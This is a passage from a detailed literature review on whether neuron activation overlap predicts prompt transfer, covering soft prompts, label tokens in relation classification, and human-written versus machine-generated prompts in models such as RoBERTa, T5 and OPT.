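In RoBERTa-base, overlap was ahead for all four types of task, so its advantage there doesn't come from sentiment alone.

### Why the correlation falls in larger models

Both the correlation and the lead shrink as the models grow. Su and colleagues guess that larger models are more redundant, meaning that different groups of neurons can perform much the same function. Two prompts could then produce the same behaviour through different neurons, and their overlap would not reflect the similarity.

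To correct for redundant neurons, they trained three prompts per task with different seeds and counted a neuron as active only if it fired under all three. Calculating overlap from these stricter patterns raised the correlation between overlap and transfer in T5-XXL from 0.369 to 0.463. If the choice between redundant neurons depends on the seed, the intersection removes the neurons that only some seeds used and keeps the ones that the task needs every time.

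However, three prompts also give a less noisy measurement than one, whether or not the model is redundant. Averaging the ordinary overlap rate over three seeds would have distinguished between the two explanations, and so would averaging the embedding measure in the same way, but they report neither. The embedding measure doesn't involve neurons, yet it also did worse in T5-XXL than in T5-base, so part of the decline may have another cause. The choice of neurons does seem to matter, since Wang and colleagues raised the average correlation on their own tasks from 0.53 to 0.71 by counting only skill neurons.

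### Prompts projected from another model

A RoBERTa prompt can't run directly on T5, because the two models represent tokens with different vectors. Su and colleagues therefore trained a small network, called a projector, to convert RoBERTa-large prompts into T5-XXL prompts. They trained one projector on MNLI, an inference task, and another on sentiment in laptop reviews, adjusting each one until the converted prompt performed the training task well.

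The MNLI projector also worked for the other two inference tasks. Its converted prompts reached 88.2% accuracy on SNLI and 82.7% on QNLI, compared with 93.4% and 95.2% for T5-XXL's own prompts. On other types of tasks, they did about as well as random prompts. The laptop projector likewise worked for other sentiment tasks but few tasks of other types.

They then measured the overlap between each converted prompt and the prompt trained on T5-XXL for the same task:

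| Projector | Its training task | Other tasks of the same type | Tasks of other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reviews | 52.4% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| MNLI | 70.7% | 56.7% | 53.4% |

Within each row, the converted prompts that work have more activation overlap than those that don't. For the MNLI projector, the embedding measure gave higher scores to the prompts that failed (4.1% against 2.7%). Su and colleagues reasonably take this as a reason to look at the model's response.

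Across the two rows, no fixed level of overlap separates prompts that switch on a task from prompts that fail to. The MNLI projector's prompts for other types of task were useless, yet they had a 53.4% overlap in active neurons, by the cosine score, with prompts that worked. The laptop projector's prompts for other sentiment tasks worked with an overlap of only 51.0%. This is a serious problem for the claim that prompts stimulate abilities distributed among neurons, or at least for using ON as evidence of it.

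### Task type and label words

Two prompts of the same type tend to overlap more and transfer better than two prompts of different types. This alone would produce a correlation between overlap and transfer, even if overlap did not help predict transfer once the type was known.

If same-type prompts always transferred best, a measure that recorded only whether two tasks were of the same type would correlate with transfer more strongly than overlap did. With tied prompts given their average rank, its correlation would be 0.86 for a sentiment target in RoBERTa, where five of the other 12 prompts are of the same type. It would be 0.65 for inference targets, which have two same-type prompts, and 0.48 for ethical judgement and paraphrase, which have one. The average over all 13 tasks would be 0.69, compared with 0.497 for overlap in RoBERTa-large.

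Since same-type prompts don't always transfer best, the true figure would be lower, but Su and colleagues don't make this comparison, which is the one that matters. Their results for both sizes of RoBERTa somewhat resemble this pattern, with the highest correlations for sentiment, then inference, then the other two types, but their results for T5-XXL don't. A fairer test would be whether overlap still picks out the better prompts when only those of the same type as the target are ranked.

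Later research on other measures of similarity has run into this problem. Researchers extract a function vector from a model's activations on a task and add it back to make the model perform that task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that one could learn "essentially nothing" about transfer from the similarity between two such vectors once the task was known. In one Mistral model, the pooled correlation was slightly negative (−0.199) because of the mix of easy and hard tasks. For tasks that models learn from examples in the prompt, *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.31 between activation similarity and transfer. It found it more useful to sort tasks into procedural ones, such as converting text to capitals, and semantic ones. That analysis used only ten trials per pair of tasks.

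Label words could also drive both overlap and transfer. Sentiment tasks used "positive" and "negative", inference tasks used "yes" and "no", and paraphrase tasks used "true" and "false". Su and colleagues measured activations in the top layers at the position where the model is about to produce one of these words. Two sentiment prompts might therefore share neurons because both make "positive" and "negative" more likely outputs, and an inference prompt might fail on sentiment because it was not trained to choose between those words.

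To check this, they replaced the label words of every task with the same numbers (1, 2 and so on) and repeated the transfer tests in RoBERTa-base. Transfer between different types of task generally didn't improve, which they take as a sign that these types need distinct abilities. The result makes it unlikely that label words are the main reason for poor transfer. But they didn't recalculate overlap for the new prompts, so label words may still account for some of the shared neurons.

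### Later tests of the measure

In *PANDA*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2022) compared neuron overlap (ON) with their own measure on five sizes of BERT, using 21 source tasks and nine target tasks. For each prompt, they ran about 100 examples through the model with and without it and subtracted one set of hidden vectors from the other. They then took the cosine similarity between two prompts' differences. The subtraction is attractive because it removes whatever the model does regardless of the prompt, which ON counts as overlap.

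Their measure correlated better with transfer at all five sizes. Their test was slightly different, because they trained each prompt on the target task for one pass through the data before measuring its performance. They also say that overlap does not adequately distinguish how tasks are related, which seems too harsh. In BERT-large, overlap averaged 74.9% for tasks of the same type and 26.8% for different types, compared with 84.0% and 17.0% for their measure.

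It is unclear whether these similarity measures help in practice. Zhong and colleagues used the similarity scores to decide how closely a new prompt should imitate a source prompt during training. In BERT-medium, the average score was 72.5 with their measure and 71.8 with overlap, but it was 72.0 when they gave every source the same weight.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Release the Powers of Prompt Tuning*. They trained RoBERTa prompts on the same 13 language tasks and transferred them to 19 image-classification tasks in a vision transformer, using a trained layer to adapt each prompt. They scored each predictor with Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Overlap averaged 0.14, so it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly. Cosine similarity averaged −0.11, slightly worse than guessing.

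Ranking the prompts by how much data they were trained on scored 0.77, which means it ordered about 89% of pairs correctly. Zhang and colleagues leave this ranking out of the formal comparison because it takes no account of the target. But their source tasks ranged from fewer than 3,000 examples to 549,000, so a prompt may transfer well mainly because it is well trained. Their result doesn't refute the earlier correlations, because moving from text to images is a much bigger jump than any in the original study, and they measured overlap in the vision model's attention layers. Still, the original study has no baseline based on dataset size, even though it reports that prompts from larger datasets often transferred better.

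### Choosing training data

Recent studies apply the idea to instruction tuning, where developers train a model further on instructions paired with good responses. If an example activates the model in the same way as a target task does, training on it might improve performance on that task. These studies test the general idea without using the ON formula.

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, studied overlap between the neurons that matter most to different tasks. They estimated how much setting each neuron's output to zero would change the error, selected the top k% for each task, and trained only those neurons. As they raised k, performance on some untrained tasks improved and overlap with those tasks' neurons increased. They suggest that overlap helps transfer but accept that it doesn't guarantee it. However, chance overlap also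 rises with k, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Raising k also meant training more neurons, which could by itself explain the improvement.

A difficulty with raw activations is that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Ma, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations*, give the example of a neuron that responds both to academic citations and to web requests, which would make two quite different texts look alike. They pass the output of one layer through a sparse autoencoder, average the resulting features over the text, and compare texts with a generalised Jaccard score:

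Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ)

This measure equals the ordinary Jaccard overlap for lists of ones and zeros, but it also accounts for how strong each feature is. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.75 on five benchmarks after training on the highest-scoring 5% of a large dataset, compared with 52.69 after training on a random 5% and 54.23 after training on the whole dataset.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models*, use raw activations instead of converting them to ones and zeros. Their method, NAIT, records how activations change between the first and last tokens of examples from the target task, finds the main direction of that change, and selects the training examples whose activations align most strongly with it. Llama 2 7B averaged 37.20 when trained on the 10% of the data that NAIT selected, compared with 35.69 for a random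 10% and 36.03 for the full set. When they selected data separately for five target benchmarks, each selection scored higher on its own benchmark than the other four did. This is the most direct evidence that matching the target matters, although some of the margins are tiny (47.81 against 47.78 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge).

An independent comparison did not reproduce the advantage. Le (2026), in *Support or Magnitude?*, tested six ways of choosing 30,000 examples from about 100,000, on three models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Random choice had an average rank of 2.73 over five benchmarks (1 is the best possible), compared with 3.40 for NAIT and 3.60 for a method based on how often neurons fire. The best method, at 2.27, favoured examples whose relevance was spread over many of the model's internal units, and didn't measure similarity to a target task. Le used much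 smaller models than Chen and colleagues and kept about 30% of the data instead of 10%. A random sample that large may already contain most of what the model needs.

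## Overlap between tokens within one input

The overlap studies so far compare activations from separate prompts or texts. In *LabelPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues instead compare activations from tokens in the same input. They wanted to explain why listing the possible answers in the prompt helps RoBERTa-large, and concluded that the list activates knowledge the model already has.

### Label tokens

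Relation classification is the task of naming the relation between two entities in a sentence. In "Mark Fisher writes for the Dayton Daily News", the correct label is "per:employee_of", where "per" stands for person. ReTACRED, the dataset used to study overlap, has 40 labels, including one for "no relation".

These labels are too long for a masked model to fill in as a single token, so Zhang and colleagues add one new token to the vocabulary for each label. A label token's starting vector is the average of the vectors for the words in its label, so the token for "per:city_of_birth" begins as a mixture of "city", "birth" and the rest. The prompt lists all the label tokens, then gives the two entities with a mask token between them. The sentence follows:

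*(40 label tokens) Mark Fisher ___ Dayton Daily News. Mark Fisher writes for the Dayton Daily News.*

To classify the sentence, the model scores its output at the mask position against each of the 40 labels and picks the highest.

### Overlap with the correct label

After training the model, Zhang and colleagues ran it on 5,648 test sentences from ReTACRED. These cover 38 relations, because they left out "no relation" and "per:country_of_birth". For every sentence they recorded which neurons in the last layer had positive activations at the mask token and at each label token. They then calculated the shared-over-sum score, which cannot exceed 0.5, and averaged it by true relation:

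r(i, j) = average overlap between the mask token and label token j, over sentences whose true relation is i

The mask token always overlapped most with the correct label's token. For "org:shareholders", this overlap was clearly higher than the overlap with any other label token. For "per:city_of_birth", the mask token also overlapped strongly with several other label tokens, all from labels containing "city".

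This design has an advantage over comparing two prompts because the wrong labels serve as a baseline. A neuron that fires for nearly every token raises the mask token's overlap with all the labels, so it can't explain why the overlap is highest for the correct one.

Zhang and colleagues infer that a label token helps to "lead the mask token" to what the model learned about that relation in pretraining. They treat overlap as a measure of the label tokens' "task-driven capability", and even as a kind of probability that two tokens are associated with the same behaviour. The scores for different labels need not add up to 1, so overlap isn't a probability in the usual sense.

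The word "lead" is also too strong. The overlap score is symmetric in the two tokens, so it cannot show which one influenced the other. Every position in RoBERTa can attend to every other, so the label token might influence the mask token, or the reverse, or the sentence might influence both.

The "city" result may also simply reflect shared words. "City of birth" and "city of death" have two of their three words in common, so if the word vectors are unrelated and of equal length, the labels' averages have a cosine similarity of 2/3 before any training. By the same reasoning, "date of birth" should start out just as close to "city of birth". Zhang and colleagues mention only the labels with "city", which may mean that something besides shared words is involved, but they don't list the scores for the others.

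### Overlap produced by the training objective

A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues train the mask token and the correct label token towards the same target. Write h for the last layer's output vector at some position and Cᵢ for the vector that represents label i. The model's score for label i is

sᵢ = Cᵢ·(Wh + b)

where W and b are trained. A softmax turns the 40 scores into probabilities p₁ to p₄₀. One part of the training loss rewards the mask token for giving a high probability to the sentence's true label. Another part, with equal weight, applies the same formula to every label token and rewards it for giving a high probability to its own label. They added this second part so that label tokens would not lose their meaning on the way through the network.

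For either token, the change in h that most quickly reduces the loss for label i is in the direction

Wᵀ(Cᵢ − p₁C₁ − p₂C₂ − … − p₄₀C₄₀)

Early in training, when the labels have roughly equal probability, this direction is almost the same for the mask token and the correct label token. Training therefore pushes their output vectors in almost the same direction, regardless of what the model learned in pretraining.

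Similar outputs tend to come from overlapping neurons. *Angles Don't Lie* (2025) argues in the other direction, from overlapping neurons to similar outputs. If a and b are the activations of two tokens, their dot product is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, and (ignoring GELU's small negative values) a neuron contributes only if it is active for both. Two tokens with no active neurons in common therefore have activation vectors at right angles, and the angle shrinks as they share more of their strongest neurons. The paper then assumes that the feed-forward block's output matrix, V, preserves angles. This can only be approximately true in RoBERTa-large, where V maps 4,096 activations to 1,024 numbers.

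The training objective makes high overlap with the correct label likely, so finding it is weak evidence of stored knowledge. The objective does not guarantee high overlap, because the loss constrains only 40 scores, which means two quite different vectors can produce the same prediction, and because part of each vector comes from the residual stream rather than the last layer's neurons. The problem is clearer in a related method from *Labels Need Prompts Too* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which gives the input and the label a prompt each and classifies by matching the vectors at their two mask tokens. Those vectors should be similar after training.

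### Which weights were trained

Su and colleagues' soft prompts left the model's pretrained weights unchanged, but *LabelPrompt* almost certainly changes them. Zhang and colleagues say their losses optimise the model's parameters and don't mention freezing any of them. They also give the attention layers separate query matrices for prompt tokens and sentence tokens. *KnowPrompt* (2021), which inspired their method, first trains its new tokens and then tunes all of the language model's weights.

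Zhang and colleagues therefore measured overlap in a model that had already learned to classify relations from labelled examples. Some of its neurons' responses may come from pretraining, but the measurement can't separate these from what the model learned afterwards. The paper also doesn't say whether this model was trained on eight examples per label, which is at most 320 sentences, or on the full training set of 58,465. A model trained on so few sentences would have to get much of its ability from pretraining.

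### Removing the label tokens

The stronger evidence in *LabelPrompt* comes from changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained the model with and without label tokens and compared F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of true relations it finds.

| Training examples | With label tokens | Without label tokens | Difference |
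|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per label | 62.1 | 57.6 | 4.5 |
| 16 per label | 63.8 | 61.6 | 2.2 |
| 32 per label | 66.7 | 64.7 | 2.0 |
| Full training set | 91.6 | 91.5 | 0.1 |

The label tokens clearly help when data is scarce. In the main results, the same method scores 61.5 with eight examples per label and 64.5 with 16, so differences of less than a point are probably noise, but the 4.5-point gain from the label tokens is well beyond that. The longer prompt doesn't explain the gain, because performance again fell considerably in the few-shot tests when mask tokens or randomly initialised trainable tokens replaced the label tokens.

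It is less clear why the tokens help. Removing them also removed the part of the loss that trains each one to predict its own label, so the experiment changed two things. That loss gives the model 40 extra predictions to learn from in every sentence, which could help on its own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that without label tokens the model has to search its full vocabulary, but this seems inconsistent with their formula, in which the model chooses only among the relation labels.

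Because the experiment removes tokens rather than neurons, the label tokens could be improving accuracy through attention, better starting vectors or the extra loss, with the shared neurons as a by-product. The full-data result gives this some support, since the model scores 91.5 at relation classification without label tokens, almost as high as with them. It might still use the same neurons, but something other than the label tokens would have to activate them.

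### Other comparisons between tokens

Tokens in one input share many neurons even when they have no task in common. Dong, Chen and Chi (2024), in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, call this flocking. They scaled each token's activation vector to the same length and found that, within a text, the same neurons tended to be relatively strong for all the tokens. This happened in nearly every layer of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They also found that the strongest neurons had low Jaccard overlap between different texts in most layers, unless they selected a large number of neurons.

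Flocking also appeared in shuffled text and in tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, where it looked if anything more consistent. Two tokens can therefore share neurons just because they are in the same input, so a baseline taken from separate inputs would be too low.

The shared neurons aren't just those for the task, either. Dong and colleagues had Llama 2 7B summarise news articles using only half of its feed-forward neurons, and scored the summaries by the words they shared with a reference summary. The full model scored 27.15. With neurons chosen from each article's own prompt, it scored 24.75, compared with 23.28 for neurons chosen from all the prompts in the dataset and 21.11 for neurons chosen from a single worked example. All three selections come from the same task, so the first presumably scored higher because its neurons were chosen for the particular article.

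Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *First Activations Matter*, go further and argue that which neurons fire depends more on earlier tokens than on the meaning of the current token. They compared 13 variations on the sentence "Almost one million people visited the city". The "Less than" version with a heading mark in front had an activation pattern closer to that of the "Almost" version with the mark than to that of the "Almost" version without it. This suggests that format matters, but it doesn't show that format matters more than meaning, because the marked "Less than" version differs from the unmarked "Almost" version in both. Thirteen sentences is also a very small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that their data is limited. Both studies used models that read from left to right, so the size of the effect may differ in RoBERTa.

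Overlap can also depend on whether the two tokens are the same. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) compared which experts a mixture-of-experts model used at matching positions in generated programs. The average Jaccard overlap was between 0.52 and 0.69 when the two tokens were the same and between 0.10 and 0.19 when they differed. Both ranges are well above the random level of about 0.016. The mask token and the label tokens are always different, so this doesn't affect *LabelPrompt*, but it would distort any comparison that mixed repeated words with new ones.

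High overlap can also occur when internal states are very different. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) fed images, audio and text into language models with fixed weights. The vectors for text stayed far from those for other inputs, yet the sets of weights that mattered most for different datasets had Jaccard overlaps of 0.65 to 0.69. These sets contained either 50% or 70% of the weights, so chance alone would give an overlap of 0.33 or 0.54. The selection rule also favours large weights, which are the same for every input, so the rule itself produces some of the overlap above chance.

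### Separating the explanations

The simplest check on *LabelPrompt* is to measure overlap before training, while the label tokens still have their initial vectors and the network still has its pretrained weights. If the mask token already overlaps most with the correct label, the training objective can't be responsible. If that pattern appears only after training, the claim about stored knowledge loses most of its support. Training with the label tokens but without their separate loss would show how much that loss contributes.

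Earlier layers are also worth measuring, because the loss acts directly on the last layer's output. This test is limited, though, because training changes every layer, and Su and colleagues found that the lower layers are less task-specific.

Shuffling the labels would be more informative. A researcher could assign each relation a token initialised from another relation's words, then train as before. For example, "per:employee_of" would get the token initialised from "city of birth". If the mask token ends up overlapping with the token assigned to its relation in training, the training objective explains the result. If it still overlaps with the token initialised from the right words, knowledge from pretraining must contribute. Reusing the same words matters because *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification* (2024) found that the choice of label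 words affects both accuracy and how many neurons have unusual activations.

A researcher could also switch off the neurons that the mask token shares with the correct label token and, as a control, switch off an equal number of other active neurons. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off neurons specific to one relation made models worse at facts involving that relation, and sometimes better at facts involving others. It is therefore plausible that particular neurons hold knowledge about relations. In *LabelPrompt*, though, the last layer feeds straight into the classifier, so switching off neurons there could easily change the answer under either explanation.

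Testing whether the label token influences the mask token requires cutting the connection between them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, did something similar in GPT2-XL and GPT-J without retraining either model. Their prompts contained solved examples, each ending in a label word such as "Positive". Blocking attention from the label words to the text before them in the first five layers changed the models' predictions substantially. Doing so in the last five layers, or isolating random words instead, had little effect. In the deeper layers, the label word that received more attention from the final position also tended to be the model's answer, but this evidence is only correlational.

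Label words can collect information that a model later uses, at least when they follow solved examples. The equivalent test for *LabelPrompt* would be to block the mask token from attending to the correct label token and check whether both the overlap and the accuracy fall. If the overlap remains, the label token did not cause it.

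## Overlap between human-written and machine-generated prompts

If neuron overlap shows that two prompts engage the same task behaviour, it should do so even when the prompts look nothing alike. Kervadec and colleagues tested this with English prompts and machine-generated prompts that ask for the same facts. They found that the two kinds activate largely different neurons, and that the overlap between them hardly predicts how often their answers agree.

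### Three ways to ask for a fact

The facts come from LAMA, a dataset in which each entry has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Lavoisier Island, "continent of" and Antarctica. Each relation is a separate task. The prompt is a template with a slot for the subject, and the model has to supply the object. Fact retrieval was chosen over tasks like translation because the prompt has to convey something about the subject matter (geography, in this example) as well as describe what to do.

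They used two models from Meta's OPT family, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, which have 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Both read from left to right and predict the next token. The prompts were of three types:

- Human-written prompts are ordinary English, such as "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is the subject and Y is the answer.
- Discrete machine-generated prompts consist of five real tokens. A search algorithm called AutoPrompt swaps tokens in and out to make the right answers more probable. For continents, it produced "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]" in OPT-1.3b.
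- Continuous machine-generated prompts are soft prompts of five vectors, from a method called OptiPrompt, so there is no text to show.

For each task, they trained ten machine-generated prompts of each type, using different random seeds. They then kept only the tasks for which every type had at least one template with more than 10% accuracy. This left 21 of the 41 tasks for OPT-350m and 24 for OPT-1.3b.

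| Prompt type | Accuracy, OPT-350m | Accuracy, OPT-1.3b | Perplexity, OPT-350m | Perplexity, OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 29.5% | 28.8% | 600 | 400 |
| Discrete machine-generated | 43.4% | 46.1% | 40,900 | 30,300 |
| Continuous machine-generated | 54.9% | 58.0% | – | – |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to the model. The discrete prompts have around 70 times the perplexity of the English ones, yet the model gets more answers right with them.

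Some of this advantage may have little to do with retrieving facts. The continent prompt contains the word "Antarctica", which is a possible answer, so it might work partly by making that answer more likely for every subject. Kervadec and colleagues also ran both methods on copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights. The discrete prompts nearly always scored 0%, and the continuous ones at best produced the most common answer for the task. This suggests that good prompts of this kind depend on pretraining, but also that training can encode in a prompt which answers are common. If that also happens in the pretrained model, the machine-generated prompts perform a slightly different task from the English ones, and it would be unsurprising if they activated different neurons.

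### Low overlap between prompt types

To measure overlap, they applied their 20% frequency threshold and the Jaccard score to pairs of templates for the same task. On a scale from 0 to 100, overlap averaged between 33 and 66 for two prompts of the same type and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different types. Overlap between types tended to be higher in the larger model. They suggest the types might converge as models grow, though two models are too few to show a trend.

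The paper doesn't report how many neurons were active, so it is hard to tell how low these numbers are. If a fraction p of neurons is active in each pattern, two unrelated patterns would have a Jaccard overlap of roughly p / (2 − p). That gives a chance score of 13 out of 100 if 23% of neurons were active, and 26 if 41% were. If only 5% were active, chance would be about 3, and even the lowest average would be well above it.

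More importantly, they never compare different tasks. An English prompt about continents might share more neurons with an English prompt about official languages than with a gibberish prompt about continents. Overlap would then mainly measure what kind of prompt the model is reading. They also don't say at which token they read the neurons. If it was the last token of the template, some of the difference in the continent example could come simply from one template ending in "of" and the other in "rough".

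Linear classifiers trained on the neuron activations in a single layer could also identify a prompt's type. The tasks in the test set were different from those in the training set, so a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising words about geography. Accuracy was well above the 50% chance level at every layer, and usually very high. On average, more than 99% of each classifier's weights were zero, so a few dozen neurons per layer were enough to identify the type.

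The classifiers generally separated discrete and continuous machine-generated prompts from each other more easily than they separated discrete prompts from English. This complicates the division between natural and unnatural prompts. Discrete prompts may be nonsense, but they consist of tokens that appeared in the model's pretraining data, while continuous prompts do not.

### Overlap and agreement

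The central test is whether overlap predicts output agreement, the share of subjects for which the model gives the same answer with two templates. If the model answers "Antarctica" for Lavoisier Island with both the English and gibberish templates, that counts as agreement, as would the same wrong answer with both. The table shows the correlation between overlap and agreement across pairs of templates.

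| Templates compared | OPT-350m | OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Discrete and discrete | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Continuous and continuous | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Human and discrete | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Human and continuous | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Discrete and continuous | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Templates of the same type that share more neurons also tend to give the same answers, but this relationship almost disappears between templates of different types. The correlation of 0.13 for human and discrete prompts in OPT-1.3b is statistically distinguishable from zero, but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in agreement.

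This is a serious problem for overlap as a general test of task behaviour. Low overlap between an English prompt and a machine-generated one is not evidence that they engage different behaviour. Different neurons can in principle produce the same output. Su and colleagues compared soft prompts only with other soft prompts, where overlap has some predictive value in these results too. But their hypothesis is that a soft prompt activates an ability the model already has. A natural way to check that is to compare the soft prompt with a written instruction for the same task, and overlap fails in that comparison.

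High overlap between prompts of different types could still be meaningful, despite the near-zero correlations. The correlation between overlap and agreement depends on how much each varies, and overlap varies little if nearly every pair of different types scores close to 20. Kervadec and colleagues don't report the spread of overlap values, and pairs of different types with high overlap may have been too rare to test.

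The correlations within types also need some care, because similar wording could produce both shared neurons and shared answers. For human prompts in OPT-350m, the similarity of the prompts' input vectors correlates at 0.73 with overlap and 0.53 with agreement. Holding input similarity constant gives a partial correlation between overlap and agreement of

(0.66 − 0.73 × 0.53) / √((1 − 0.73²)(1 − 0.53²)) ≈ 0.47

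For English prompts, overlap contains information about the output that input similarity doesn't. The same calculation gives only about 0.20 for discrete machine-generated prompts and 0.14 for continuous ones. In OPT-1.3b, the figures are 0.36 for English prompts, 0.12 for discrete prompts and −0.11 for continuous ones. For machine-generated prompts, overlap therefore adds little to a direct comparison of the prompts.

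The results within types may also be inflated, because the pseudo-code in the paper's appendix compares every template with every template for the same task, including itself. A template has 100% overlap and 100% agreement with itself, so if these pairs stayed in the analysis, they inflated the results within types but not between them. The effect could be large. With six templates per task, a sixth of the pairs would be self-comparisons. Suppose the other pairs averaged 40% on both measures, with standard deviations of 20 points and no correlation. Adding the self-comparisons would produce a correlation of 0.6. These pairs may well have been removed, though the paper doesn't mention it, and the failure between types stands in either case.

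### Neurons typical of each prompt type

Kervadec and colleagues then asked what kind of neurons each prompt type activates. They called a neuron typical of a prompt type if it was in the top 20% for how often that type activated it and in the bottom 20% for every other type. They also applied a gradient filter, keeping only neurons in the top quarter for how strongly a small change in their activation would affect the probability of the model's top answer.

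Very few neurons passed the threshold. OPT-350m has about 98,000 feed-forward neurons, of which 14 were typical of human prompts, 4 of discrete prompts and 58 of continuous prompts. In OPT-1.3b, which has about twice as many neurons, the numbers were 6, 4 and 238. The paper reports similar results with looser thresholds.

To interpret these neurons, they ran the models on Wikipedia text and listed the 500 vocabulary items that went with the highest average activation of each one. They then ranked the items for each prompt type by

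(count of the item in the type's lists) × log(P(item, type) / (P(item) × P(type)))

This score is high for items that appear in one type's lists more often than their overall frequency would predict. In OPT-350m, the top items for human prompts were nearly all English words, including "why", "does", "noticed" and "really". For discrete prompts they included many programming terms, such as "iterator", "filename" and "json", and for continuous prompts they were mostly punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters. The results in OPT-1.3b were similar, except that discrete prompts had more ordinary words.

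From this they tentatively conclude that only natural-language prompts activate "a genuinely linguistic circuit", while the model has accidentally developed separate pathways for unnatural input. The word "circuit" goes beyond the evidence, because they didn't examine how the neurons connect. For discrete prompts, the claim also depends on just four neurons in each model. They acknowledge that the method of linking neurons to words is noisy and sensitive to rare tokens.

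The selection rule excludes any neuron that all three prompt types activate, because such a neuron can't be typical of one type. It would also tend to exclude a neuron that stores facts about continents, because that neuron would be active in one task and not across all of them. The remaining neurons probably reflect how the prompt looks, and the analysis can't rule out that the model later retrieves the fact through the same neurons for all three types.

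The gradient filter is a sensible precaution, since it removes neurons to which the output is insensitive. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and may not predict what happens when a neuron is switched off, which was not tested. A direct test would silence the 58 neurons typical of continuous prompts in OPT-350m and check whether those prompts fail while English ones keep working, silencing 58 other active neurons as a control.

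They say the paper's main limitation is that it describes how processing differs without explaining why. In particular, they don't know how neurons that respond to punctuation could help a model name a continent. They also note that they tested only one model family, in English, on one kind of task and with two methods for generating prompts.

### Later evidence on separate pathways

Later work supports the finding that natural and machine-generated prompts look different inside a model, but gives little support to the stronger claim that they depend on separate pathways.

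Much of this work uses pairs of prompts with matching effects. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) found that many natural prompts have an "evil twin", an unreadable prompt that makes the model behave similarly. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the group behind the original overlap study, searched for ten-token prompts that produce exactly the same continuation as a passage of English. For instance, Pythia-6.9B wrote "attack the body's own tissues" after a passage ending in "causing the body's immune cells to", and also after a jumble of fragments that includes "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends in "they".

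The machine-generated prompts were easier to interpret than they look. The last token mattered most, and it usually led naturally into the first word of the continuation. Of the earlier tokens, some were keywords loosely related to the meaning, some were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and roughly a fifth could be removed without changing the output.

Natural prompts behaved much the same way. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the English passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the hardest to remove. They conclude that machine-generated prompts exploit the way language models process text in general. This conclusion differs considerably in emphasis from the earlier paper's account of distinct pathways, but doesn't refute it, because the follow-up didn't measure neurons. Two prompts could depend equally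 on their last token and still activate different neurons.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) came closest to a causal test in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They generated evil twins for 17 open models with up to about 3 billion parameters, and for a small model trained on children's stories. A linear classifier could distinguish natural prompts from their twins with high accuracy using a few coordinates of the last token's vector, which agrees with the earlier result in OPT. Surprisingly, the classifiers did little better than chance at distinguishing natural prompts from random ones. If that is right, the difference comes from something particular to optimised prompts, not from unnatural input in general, as Kervadec and colleagues had proposed.

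Melamed and colleagues then zeroed the coordinates that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's ten most probable next tokens changed. They expected larger changes for the machine-generated prompts. In most layers, the changes were about equal for both kinds, and larger than when random coordinates were zeroed. So the model's predictions depend on these coordinates for both kinds of prompt. A few layers, mainly the first and last, were exceptions in some models.

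This is only moderate evidence against separate pathways. The coordinates belong to the vector that leaves each layer, and all the neurons in that layer and earlier ones contribute to it. Zeroing a coordinate is therefore much less precise than switching off a neuron, and the test could miss a set of neurons that only machine-generated prompts activate. In the same study, predictions read from the middle layers of the instruction-tuned models differed between twins, then converged again in the last few layers. That is at least compatible with the models reaching the same answer by different routes.

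Work on larger models suggests that some unnatural prompts are garbled versions of natural ones. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used two 7-billion-parameter models to search for garbled versions of short texts, then asked other models questions about the garbled versions. On texts about invented entities, GPT-4o answered 88% of the questions correctly from the garbled version, compared with 98% from the original and 61% from a version with shuffled words and added symbols. On simple arithmetic problems, it answered 53% correctly from the garbled version, compared with 95% from the original. In Llama 3 8B, the tokens that most affected the output tended to come from the original text, and the model's internal vectors for the two versions became more similar as it read the question.

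This looks like ordinary comprehension of noisy text. But Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their garbled texts inevitably contain words from the originals, and their search rewards strings that a model can translate back into English. AutoPrompt doesn't select for this, so the result may not apply to prompts like the one for continents.

Gibberish prompts can still work on a 2026 model. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) generated prompts from digits, punctuation and consonant clusters, with just enough English to specify the answer format. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with such a prompt and 41.1% with the best of seven standard prompting methods. The effect was far from universal. Compared with the best standard method in their main results, gibberish scored about the same on OLMo-3-7B (35.6% against 34.4%) and clearly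 worse on Llama-3.2-1B (29.3% against 40.0%). They leave the internal mechanism open.

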